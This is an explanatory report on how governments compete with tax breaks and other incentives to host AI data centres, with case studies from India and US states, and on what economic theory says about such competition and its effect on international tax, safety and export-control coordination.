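# Subsidy races for AI data centres and their effect on international coordination

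## What is a subsidy race for AI data centres, and what could it undermine?

Governments compete to host the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence. They offer tax holidays (periods in which a company owes little or no tax on a qualifying investment), exemptions from sales tax, cheap land and power, fast permits and sometimes lighter rules. A subsidy race occurs when governments raise their offers in response to each other to win the same investment. Such a race costs public money and may also weaken the common rules that governments have made, or hope to make, on taxing multinational companies, on the safety of AI systems and on the export of AI chips.

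A contest between Indian states became public in October 2025, when Google announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power plant. According to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025), a state government order promised Google's local company Rs 22,000 crore over time (about $2.5 billion; a crore is ten million) on an investment of Rs 87,520 crore. The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* lists the incentives: a quarter off the market price of 480 acres of land, a quarter off the price of water for ten years, cheaper electricity for about fifteen years, and a refund of state sales tax during construction. Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of neighbouring Karnataka, asked whether any state could afford this. Nara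 Lokesh, the IT minister of Andhra Pradesh, answered that some neighbours were "already feeling the burn". Aruna's *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (2026) reports that the site is due to open on that date.

The quarrel does not show that Karnataka had bid for the same site. Each state had a standing offer that any developer could compare with the others. Karnataka took 10 per cent off the price of up to ten acres outside its capital region, Tamil Nadu up to 50 per cent, and Maharashtra permanently exempted data centres from electricity duty. An Andhra Pradesh official told The News Minute that Google's terms were standard, while a Karnataka official said they went far beyond anything Karnataka gave. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a race in the strict sense, with each host responding to the last offer, and how much is generous policies that states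 adopted independently.

The competition soon reached national tax law. On 1 February 2026 India's finance minister announced that foreign companies serving customers abroad from Indian data centres would pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026). Foreign companies had feared that using a data centre in India might expose their worldwide income to Indian tax, according to GDN Online's *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres*. The government explained the tax break in the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) by saying that "countries are competing to attract large-scale data centre investments".

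AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house and power them. A host is the country, state or locality where a data centre stands, so India and Andhra Pradesh are both hosts of Google's site. Google is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Many hosts are therefore bargaining with a few companies. All five are American, so the US government has authority over their head offices.

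### Why a data centre is an unusual prize

An AI data centre is a large building full of servers, with electrical equipment to power them, cooling systems, and fast networks that let thousands of chips work on one job. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. It assumes that IT equipment, chiefly chips, accounts for around 70 per cent of the capital cost, and cites Bank of America research that puts the share at about 80 per cent. This equipment costs roughly the same everywhere, so countries differ mainly in the cost of land, construction labour, and electrical and cooling work. A country that halved all of those other costs would reduce the total by only 10 to 15 per cent.

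Companies also replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a host that exempts servers from sales tax gives up revenue again with each replacement. The investment firm New Street Research estimates that the equipment's loss of value costs about seven times as much per year as the electricity.

Uniform chip prices give hosts a reason to bid, because policy is one of the few ways left to compete on cost. But the chip bill is so large compared with anything a host controls that, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude, subsidies must be very big to change a project's economics much.

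Jobs are a small part of what the host gets in return. Lokesh promised 188,000 jobs from Google's investment, according to Lokmat Times' *Google will change Vizag’s landscape like Microsoft transformed Hyderabad* (2025), but that total presumably includes construction and knock-on work. Another project in the same city is a better guide. Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026) reports that it is expected to employ up to 1,000 people, or about one for every $3.5 million invested. At that ratio, Google's site would employ fewer than 3,000.

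Distance from customers matters less for AI data centres than for most industries. Training, the long computation that produces a model, can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity, as Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media (2026). Inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, should happen nearer to users because they notice small delays, but it can still happen across a border. Some Malaysian data centres, for example, serve Singapore, where land and power are scarce. Data centres once spread out to be close to users, but *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes a shift towards large regional clusters. A host country can therefore attract a data centre whose customers all live elsewhere. India's tax holiday covers sales to foreign customers but not to Indian ones.

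### Who hosts AI compute, and who wants more

In May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China hosted 15 per cent, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share for that year at under 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which uses customs records instead of lists of known clusters, estimates that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two methods measure different things, so the lower Chinese figure is not evidence of a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because so little information about the clusters is public.

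AI data centres are also unevenly distributed within the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that AI-oriented data centres had 13.8 gigawatts of power capacity worldwide in 2024. Two-thirds of that capacity was in the United States, led by Texas, Virginia and Tennessee. Companies' disclosed plans would raise the world total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with a quarter of it in Texas.

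These are shares of a total that is growing very fast. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that pace held for two more years, about nine-tenths of the world's compute by then would be new, and most of it would not yet have a host today. This largely explains why so many governments think they have a chance of attracting some.

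Many countries want to host AI data centres. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" programme in June 2025, though by June 2026 no construction had begun. The United Arab Emirates offers energy and capital. Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026, and GZERO Media also names Mauritius and Costa Rica among the small countries that want a share. The two leading powers, the United States and China, encourage them. The United States promotes exports of American AI hardware and software partly in the hope that countries which adopt them will find it hard to switch, and Chinese companies are building data centres in Kenya and Indonesia.

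### The rules at stake

Governments have coordinated most on tax. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals' profits in each country. If a host charges a company only 5 per cent, another government, usually that of the parent company's home country, may collect the missing 10 points as a top-up tax. A tax holiday then helps the company less, and the revenue the host gives up may go to another government. India's scheme shows a limit of the minimum tax. An Indian company that runs a data centre for its foreign parent may declare a profit equal to 15 per cent of its costs, so $100 million of costs yields $15 million of taxable profit in India. India does not tax what the parent earns from customers abroad. In January 2026, governments also agreed to exempt groups with American headquarters, which include the five largest hyperscalers,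 from top-up taxes charged by countries other than the host.

On AI safety there is much less to undermine, because most of the rules are national or do not yet exist. These rules would require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them against theft and report accidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. They argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. A government keen to attract investment might instead become a haven, drawing in activity by exempting it from rules that other hosts enforce. GZERO Media compares small countries' competition for data centres with their earlier competition for banks and offshore finance. The comparison has some merit, but money moves between jurisdictions at almost no cost, whereas a data centre takes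 two years or more to build.

Export controls are rules, chiefly American and aimed mainly at China, that require a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or users. They depend on other governments' cooperation because chips can enter a third country legally and then leave it illegally, and a government that wants more data centres has a motive not to scrutinise its importers. Malaysia, one of Asia's main destinations for data centres, introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025 under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 its authorities reported intercepting servers worth $12.2 million that carried a false customs declaration, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister has nonetheless refused any condition that would keep Chinese investors out.

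### What must be true for the worry to hold

Competition for data centres weakens a rule only if the offers are real and rising, they change either where compute goes or what a host is willing to enforce, and the rule depends on the host.

Governments clearly make large offers to data centres. In the United States, 36 of the 50 states give them tax incentives, as Hong (2026) reported in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*. It is less clear that the offers keep rising. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?*, governors or governors-elect in Wisconsin and in all four states that border Indiana have paused their sales tax exemptions for data centres or support scaling them back. If several governments cut back at once, a subsidy race may end without any agreement between them.

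Subsidies may not change where companies build, since a company may collect one for a site it would have chosen anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a project's speed matters more to its returns than typical American state tax breaks do. But competition for data centres can weaken a rule even if no compute moves. A host government can keep a law on its books but decline to pay for inspectors, which reassures investors who are already there.

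International law lets a state regulate activity on its territory and the conduct of its own nationals, including companies, abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled 775 data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. Adding the compute on American soil, they estimate that the US government could claim some jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's total. The estimate is rough because they could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment outside the United States, and they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Still, it suggests that a rule applying to operators could survive considerable competition between host countries if the US government wanted to enforce it.

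However, a legal claim over a company does not give a government control of what happens in the company's buildings. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the AI supply chain, a government's options depend on whether it is home to a firm or only to the firm's operations, and that neither guarantees control. American chip rules need both kinds of authority. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company operates (Quartz, 2026). Because the requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered, no host country can waive it. But checking where the chips go after they arrive is largely a job for the host's customs officers. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the country could not enforce the latest American rules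 "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

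## What are governments offering, and what does it cost them?

Governments can subsidise data centres by giving up tax on equipment, property or profits. They can also give cash, sell power below the usual price, or save developers time with quick permits and early grid connections. American states mostly give up tax on equipment, while India's national government gives up tax on profits. This difference matters for international coordination because the global minimum tax applies to profits, not to sales tax exemptions.

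Most of the published cost figures come from American states. They are large and recent, and officials have often had to correct them.

### Sales tax exemptions in the United States

Companies in the United States normally pay sales tax on machinery they buy for their own use, but most states waive this tax for data centres. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), written for Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks subsidies to companies, counted 32 states with tax incentives for data centres. Seven months later the organisation's count was 36, according to Stateline's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 38 by April 2026, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, counts 40 with "some sort of subsidy". The rise is probably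 due partly to new laws and partly to looser definitions.

LeRoy and Tarczynska report that the exemptions cover foundations, servers, racks, cabling, batteries, back-up generators, chillers and security software. Texas also waives its 6.25 per cent sales tax on a data centre's electricity, according to The Texas Tribune. To qualify there, the owner of a site larger than 100,000 square feet must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay at least 120 per cent of the area's median salary. Fortune (2026) reports minimum investments of $450 million in Kentucky, $250 million in Illinois, $150 million in Virginia and as little as $2 million in parts of Maryland.

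LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that such conditions no longer exclude anyone, since most states wrote them when data centres were far smaller. They call the exemptions "virtually automatic". In April 2025 they found no state that limited what one company could save or what the programme could cost in a year. Most exemptions run for decades, and six states had set no end date.

Officials have struggled to forecast the cost of a programme like this. When Texas created its data centre tax exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected to lose at most $14 million in the next two-year budget. They now expect to lose more than $3 billion in the 2028–29 budget (Gainey 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*). Most of the error is recent. In February 2023 the state comptroller forecast a cost of about $130 million for fiscal 2025, and in January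 2025 raised that forecast to $1 billion.

In May 2025 Georgia expected to waive about $327 million in sales tax for data centres in fiscal 2026. Eight months later the governor's budget office put the figure at $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026).

Two published figures for the cost of Virginia's data centre tax breaks differ, though they appear to cover the same year. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025, while Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives $1.6 billion for the most recent fiscal year. The larger figure is the total savings that 56 operators reported to the state, which were not independently checked,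 and it includes tax that local and regional bodies would have received.

The smaller figure, $1.6 billion, is probably the state's own loss. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 487* (2026) describes it as a rise of 118 per cent in a year, which implies about $734 million the year before. Virginia's audited accounts for fiscal 2024 show $732.8 million, counting state tax only. But on these numbers the state's share of the total would have jumped from 57 to 82 per cent in one year, so the two series probably also record purchases at different times. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programmes for the state legislature, has a third series, which puts the loss at $1 billion for fiscal 2024, according to Virginia Business.

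| State | Annual cost | Year | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, projected | State and local sales tax | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Virginia | $1.94 billion | Fiscal 2025 | State, regional and local sales tax, as operators reported it | Virginia Department of Taxation |
| Texas | $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2026, projected | State sales tax only, including tax on electricity | The Texas Tribune |
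| Illinois | $371 million | 2023 | State and local tax, as companies reported it | LeRoy and Tarczynska |

The Illinois figure is old. More recently, the Texas Tribune put Texas's exemption at about $1 billion. Six other states were each losing more than $100 million a year when LeRoy and Tarczynska compiled their list.

Virginia's state treasury bears most of the loss from its data-centre tax exemption, while local governments collect most of the gain. JLARC's staff estimated that the exemption cost an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, before counting tax from the business it attracted. That business paid $179.4 million a year in state tax, or 22 cents for each dollar forgone, according to *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (Potomac Local News, 2026). This calculation leaves out property tax, which goes to cities and counties. Loudoun County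 alone expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centres this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026).

Virginia's Department of Taxation expects data centre investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to yield $3.6 billion in local tax and $1.7 billion in state tax over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in exemptions. The exemptions would account for less of this revenue if some of the companies would have built in Virginia anyway.

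Local governments don't always gain overall, though. A state that certifies a data centre usually waives the local part of the sales tax as well, whether or not the town agrees. According to LeRoy and Tarczynska, Georgia's localities lost $136 million this way in 2025.

### Why the cost follows chip spending

The annual cost of an uncapped exemption is the tax rate multiplied by the value of what qualifying companies buy that year. The state government does not set that amount, and most of the spending now goes on servers. In Virginia, exempt equipment and software made up 68 per cent of operators' investment in fiscal 2025, close to the 70 per cent that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for an AI data centre.

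Take a data centre that costs $10 billion, of which $7 billion is servers, in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax and a 20-year exemption. The operator saves $420 million when it first fills the building. Virginia's Department of Taxation treats five years as the usual life of the equipment, so the operator buys servers four times, in years 0, 5, 10 and 15. If each round costs the same, the exemption is worth

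4 × $7 billion × 0.06 = $1.68 billion.

Three-quarters of the exemption's cost comes after the data centre opens, when the host has already had the construction jobs. The total also depends on things the host can't control. If each generation of servers costs 50% more than the last, the exemption costs $3.4 billion for the same building. If the operator replaces its servers every seven years instead of every five, it buys them only three times and the cost falls to $1.26 billion. These totals don't discount later years. The Department of Taxation notes that more companies are moving to longer replacement cycles, which would reduce the cost to states somewhat.

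Virginia's totals are consistent with this arithmetic. Exempt purchases rose 53 per cent between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, from $21.7 billion to $33.2 billion. Tax savings rose 50 per cent, while jobs at the data centres that claimed the exemption rose 18 per cent.

Tax exemptions for replacement servers seem to have cost Washington state, which has hosted data centres since before the AI boom, more than exemptions for new data centres. The governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year by taxing replacement servers again, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. Ending the remaining exemption, for servers and installation work in new data centres, would raise a little over $25 million. The comparison is rough because the projections were made at different times.

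### Property tax, power, grants and speed

Property tax breaks are less common than sales tax exemptions and vary more from place to place. Iowa and Montana passed statewide ones, while Indiana and Mississippi let cities and counties negotiate them, according to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*. AutoInformed reports a Good Jobs First estimate that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta saved $616 million in Oregon property tax between 2016 and 2025. Critics accuse some places, such as Fulton County in Georgia, of assessing data centres at less than they are worth, which would give them a tax break without a vote. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks.

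A few states also forgo tax on profits. Mississippi exempts data centre profits from its income tax, and others give credits against theirs.

Data centres can get cheaper power in two ways. A utility may agree a special rate, often without publishing it, or the state may waive tax on the electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs at full load all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the bill is $438 million and the Texas tax exemption saves the operator about $27 million a year. The exemption on servers in the worked example above is worth more, at $84 million a year, even though that data centre would probably be much smaller than a gigawatt.

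Direct grants to data centres are rarer in the American states, but the federal government has made them possible. A presidential order of July 2025 provides for loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output, according to a summary by India's Press Information Bureau, which was arguing for India's own scheme. The order covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and also offers faster federal permits and sites on federal land. Speeding up a project costs a treasury very little and matters a great deal to the project's returns, so it may be the best value of anything a host can offer. Other electricity customers may still pay for it if a rushed connection strains the grid.

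### Megadeals and what the public can see

A megadeal is a very large subsidy package for a single project. The best-known example is Louisiana's support for Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Richland Parish. The state exempts Hyperion's equipment from state and local sales tax for 20 years. *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion in tax breaks* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Sherwood News estimate that Meta will save about $3.3 billion, based on a combined tax rate of 9.56 per cent and roughly $35 billion of AI chips. The headline cost of $10 billion evidently leaves out most of the chips. The estimate covers only one purchase of chips, so Meta would save as much again if it replaced them once at the same price. Meta expects Hyperion to support more than 500 permanent jobs, so the first $3.3 billion comes to over $6 million per job.

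Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a larger nominal subsidy than Hyperion, spread over a much longer time. Good Jobs First estimates that Amazon will save about $4 billion through a 50-year tax abatement and about $4 billion through a separate 35-year tax break on technology and property, for a total of $8.2 billion. Meta receives most of Hyperion's subsidy as soon as it buys the chips, so the two totals are hard to compare. If Amazon's savings arrived evenly and were discounted at 5 per cent a year, they would be worth about $3.3 billion today, much the same as Hyperion's.

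These deals are large relative to a state's budget but much smaller relative to the industry's. On the figures above, Georgia, Virginia and Texas together forgo about $5.7 billion a year. Angelo puts this year's spending on data centres at nearly $700 billion, so three of the most generous states are forgoing the equivalent of less than 1 per cent of it.

A tax break negotiated with one company can become available to others. In 2023 Virginia agreed with Amazon to extend its sales tax exemption from 2035 to 2040 in return for at least $35 billion of investment and 1,000 jobs. The legislature wrote the terms into law and added a further extension to 2050 for $100 billion and 2,500 jobs. STACK Americas, another operator, now wants to use the same law for a $73 billion campus, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*, and has told the state that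 the project won't happen otherwise. Richard Stuart, a state senator who voted for the law, now says the state "gave away the farm."

Lists of megadeals, such as Good Jobs First's, work best when a government has announced an award to a named company. They tend to miss automatic exemptions, which companies receive without negotiating and many states do not break down by recipient. Only 11 of the 36 states in Good Jobs First's November 2025 study name the companies that benefit. Virginia does not, although JLARC found that five companies received 82 per cent of the benefit there, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group. Texas names 121 data centres but refused the Texas Tribune's request for the amounts. The Good Jobs First study also left out property tax abatements and discounted utility rates, according to Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are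 often concealed*, so it understates how much is undisclosed.

Fourteen states did not disclose how much they lose to data centre tax breaks as of April 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Indiana is one of them, although it names the recipients, while Georgia and Virginia publish a total but no names. Louisiana publishes neither, so the Hyperion figure comes from a news organisation's calculation. Some states' tax privacy laws prevent disclosure. Companies also use non-disclosure agreements, code names and subsidiaries to keep deals secret. Meta, for instance, holds its Louisiana tax breaks through a company called Laidley LLC.

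Because of this secrecy, a governor who hears that another state has made a better offer often cannot check it, and neither can anyone who studies the contest later.

### India's exemption to 2047

India's offer is nearly the reverse of the American one. India taxes the company that owns the building and the servers, but exempts the foreign company that sells computing from them. The exemption is in a schedule to the Income-tax Act, 2025. TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, reproduces the text proposed in the Finance Bill, which Parliament has since passed.

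The exemption covers only foreign companies that the central government has named in an official notification and that file the information the rules prescribe. The government can therefore decline to name a company, a choice that most American states have given up. The exemption runs until the end of the tax year that closes on 31 March 2047, about twice as long as India's exemptions usually last, according to *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026), an analysis by tax lawyers at the Indian firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan.

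An Indian company must own and operate the data centre, which needs approval under a government scheme and a notification from the electronics ministry. The foreign company may not own or operate any of the physical infrastructure or "any resources" of the data centre. However, the Indian company can be a subsidiary of the foreign one, so an American hyperscaler can meet this requirement through an Indian legal entity. The government clearly expects this arrangement, since it has set a special profit margin for it.

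The ban on owning "any resources" may cause more trouble. The law counts servers as part of the data centre, so the Indian company apparently has to own the chips. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that the law does not define "own" or "operate" for arrangements such as a rack reserved for one customer. They add that a foreign company that keeps proprietary equipment in the building could face complications. That could matter for Google, which designs its own AI chips.

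The special margin is a safe harbour of 15 per cent on costs, which tax inspectors accept without detailed checks. They can otherwise dispute the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, because a low price moves profit out of the country. At India's usual company tax rate of about 25 per cent, an Indian subsidiary that declares this margin pays roughly $38 million in tax on each $1 billion of costs, whether its parent earns nothing from the data centre or $2 billion. The subsidiary owns the chips, which raises its costs and therefore the tax that India collects.

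Sales to users in India must go through a reseller that is an Indian company, and the reseller's profit stays taxable. The government presents this as a way to keep taxing domestic business, but Vasudevan and colleagues think a cloud provider can argue that what it earns from its Indian reseller is exempt too. If the tax authorities accept that argument, India will tax only the reseller's margin on domestic sales. The lawyers are less sure that the exemption helps a company such as a video-streaming service, which uses the servers in the background and earns its money from subscriptions.

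India's exemption removes a tax risk that had worried foreign companies, as long as they meet every condition. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, roughly a fixed place through which it does business. Indian tribunals have read this term broadly. In 2007 a tax tribunal in Delhi found that Galileo, a travel-booking company, had a permanent establishment because of the computer terminals it had supplied to Indian travel agents. In 2018 another tax body reached a similar view of processors that Mastercard used on customers' premises, even though an Indian subsidiary owned them, because it considered control more important than ownership. A foreign cloud company that only rented Indian servers might therefore have had a permanent establishment too. Even with the exemption, a company with some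 other taxable presence in India can still owe tax on it.

The cost to India is difficult to estimate, and the Press Information Bureau's explainer gives no figure for lost revenue. India is giving up a claim it might have lost in court, and the companies involved might not have come while the claim stood. It could therefore lose very little revenue in the next few years, but a great deal by the 2040s if Indian data centres come to serve much of the world.

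### Other countries' offers

Offers elsewhere more often come with conditions about energy. Singapore gives efficient data centres a ten-year holiday from corporate tax, and Malaysia, Thailand and Japan link tax relief to sustainability, innovation or regional development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks’ Public Impact Depends on Their Design* (2026), an opinion article by a director of Prism Power Group. Finland has given tax relief to data centres that reuse their waste heat. EU state aid rules left Finland less choice, because they require tax breaks to serve environmental or regional aims. The EU is therefore a rare case in which host countries have already accepted a common limit on what they may offer investors.

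The United Kingdom relies more on speed, using AI zones meant to coordinate power, permits and infrastructure. However, enterprise zone incentives also support one £2 billion project in Watford.

In September 2025, Brazil's government issued a provisional measure to suspend federal taxes on equipment for data centres that used clean power and set aside part of their capacity for the Brazilian market. Such measures lapse unless Congress turns them into law. India, by contrast, gives its clearest benefit to companies that serve customers abroad, so hosting their data centres brings India investment and some tax, but not necessarily compute for local use.

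### Is a sales tax exemption a subsidy?

*Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes the premise of most American cost figures. It argues that a generally available exemption for business inputs is not a subsidy and brings the tax code closer to a neutral base. The Tax Foundation explains that economists tend to favour exempting inputs because a sales tax should fall on final consumers. If a shop pays tax on its cloud computing, and the cloud company has paid tax on its servers, both taxes end up in the price of a shirt, and the customer then pays sales tax on top. Economists call this tax pyramiding.

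The industry also defends tax exemptions as a matter of fairness. States routinely exempt manufacturers' equipment, and Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told the Texas Tribune that they should treat data centres like any other manufacturer. On this view, a state would be favouring factories if it taxed their machines more lightly than servers.

Michel's argument applies only to exemptions that every business can claim, and few of those in the table above are that broad. The Tax Foundation itself notes that data centre exemptions often come with conditions, and the Reason Foundation, another libertarian group, finds that virtually all the states' data centre breaks are conditional. In Virginia, a dental practice that buys a server pays sales tax on it, while a company that invests $150 million and creates 50 well-paid jobs does not, even though both servers are business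 inputs. The argument also does not cover a property tax abatement for one named site or a special electricity rate.

The dispute affects how to read the totals. LeRoy and Tarczynska measure cost against a system in which data centres pay the full sales tax. Measured against a system in which no business pays sales tax on its equipment, Georgia's $2.5 billion would not count as a cost of favouring data centres. The real degree of favour lies between the two and depends on how many other businesses in the state are already exempt. Whether the exemption counts as favouring data centres matters less for competition between hosts. An exemption open to every business still makes a state cheaper for a data centre than a neighbour that taxes servers, and it gives the neighbour the same reason to match it.

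## What does economic theory say about governments bidding for investment?

When a state matches its neighbour's tax exemption, it may be removing a bad tax or joining a contest that leaves both states poorer. Economists have modelled both outcomes, and their models differ mainly in their assumptions about who pays for the offers and whether the side effects stay within the host's borders.

### Competition as a market for public services

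The favourable view goes back to the American economist Charles Tiebout. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), he asked how a government could learn which public services people want, since people have a reason to understate what they want if they expect to pay accordingly. He proposed that people reveal what they want by moving. If many towns offer different mixes of services and taxes, a family that wants good schools moves to a town that has them and pays for them there.

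In one of his examples, lifeguards' wages rise, and so do taxes in towns with beaches. Residents who care little about the beach move to towns without one, and the country ends up employing fewer lifeguards, much as shoppers buy less of a good when its price rises. This happens without a central planner knowing how much anyone values the beach.

Other economists extended Tiebout's argument from households to companies. In their version, towns use precise zoning to decide what companies may build, and a local tax then works like a fee for local services. A county would charge a data centre enough to cover the cost of the roads and fire protection it needs and the noise it makes. If the county charged more, the data centre would go elsewhere, and if it charged less, the county would lose money on every site. Competition would therefore push the tax down to the cost of hosting, but no lower.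 On this view, a tax cut can be beneficial if the tax was above that cost. *Limits to Competition* (Agrawal, 2023) notes that competition may also restrain governments that would otherwise spend too much on themselves, before discussing the harms of competition.

Tiebout needed seven assumptions, including that residents can move freely, know every town's taxes and services, and live on dividends, so jobs don't tie them down. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version of the theory works only under assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". When he relaxed them, the towns sometimes reached an inefficient outcome or no stable outcome. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, fitted a model to realistic data and found large losses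 when towns relied on property taxes, although a fixed charge per resident could have made the same system efficient.

Tiebout also assumed that one town's services do not affect other towns, an assumption that matters most for safety rules. He knew it was often false. He wrote that his own town suffers if its neighbour has inadequate law enforcement, and he thought that large effects of this kind could justify some form of joint government.

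### Why every host may tax too little

Companies that can move their capital create a problem that Tiebout's model leaves out. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) analyses the problem for identical local governments. John Wilson independently reached a similar result in the same year.

Suppose a host taxes each dollar of capital at a rate t and spends the money on public services. If companies have invested k dollars there, public spending is g = tk. Capital can earn a return r elsewhere, and the host is too small to affect r. Companies therefore invest until the last dollar earns r + t before tax.

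Suppose the host raises t by a small amount, Δt. Investors must still earn r after tax or they will leave, so residents bear the increase through lower earnings on land and other things that cannot move. Their loss is k × Δt.

The host does not collect that much, because some capital leaves. Let ε be the percentage by which capital falls when the tax rate rises by 1 per cent. The extra revenue is then k × Δt × (1 − ε). Dividing the residents' loss by the extra revenue gives the cost to residents of each additional dollar of public money:

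k × Δt ÷ [k × Δt × (1 − ε)] = 1/(1 − ε).

If ε is 0.5, a dollar of public spending seems to cost two dollars. A host with $100 million of capital and a 5 per cent tax raises $5 million. If it increases the rate to 5.1 per cent, which is a 2 per cent rise, capital falls by 1 per cent to $99 million and revenue becomes $5.049 million. Residents lose about $100,000 and the host gains $49,000.

A government that faces this price will turn down a road repair worth $1.60 to residents for each dollar spent. But the hosts as a group don't face this price. If they all raise the tax by the same amount, capital has nowhere better to go, so no investment moves. The return r falls by the full increase, and a dollar of public spending costs one dollar. Acting separately, every host turns down a repair that would be worth making if they all raised the tax together.

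Zodrow and Mieszkowski found that hosts also undersupply services that companies themselves use, unless better services make capital much less sensitive to tax. Hosts that compete by cutting taxes could therefore end up with too few of the roads and power lines that data centres need.

The result depends on the host having no better tax. If it can raise enough from a fixed charge on each resident, its best tax on capital is zero and public services don't suffer. A zero tax on servers therefore doesn't prove that a race is harmful. It is more worrying in a state that pays for schools largely from sales tax than in one with other sources of money.

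The model also assumes a fixed national stock of capital. That is a fair description of AI chips over a year or two, since factories can make only so many, and a chip that goes to Georgia is unavailable to Ohio. If all hosts raised taxes on chips together, the technology companies and their suppliers would probably bear most of the tax. In the longer run, the higher tax could reduce the total number of chips bought, which would be a real drawback of a joint increase.

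### Why small hosts undercut large ones

Host countries differ in size, and this affects which of them gain from a race. Suppose a small country has a tax base of 10, a large one has a base of 90, and both charge 30 per cent. The small country collects 3. If it cuts its rate to 20 per cent and attracts 10 of its neighbour's base, it collects 4. The large country would have no reason to make the same cut, which would reduce the revenue from its existing base by a third. Even if it attracted its neighbour's entire base, its total revenue would fall from 27 to 20.

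Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, found in a formal analysis of this contest that differences in size make the inefficiency worse for both countries. They also compared two remedies, a common rate and a minimum rate. The small country loses from any common rate between the two rates the countries would choose on their own. In the example above, it would collect only 2.7 at a common rate of 27 per cent, because the base it had attracted would return to the large country. A minimum rate anywhere in the same range helps both countries. The small country must raise its rate, but the large one then loses less of its base and can raise its own rate too, so the small country still has an advantage.

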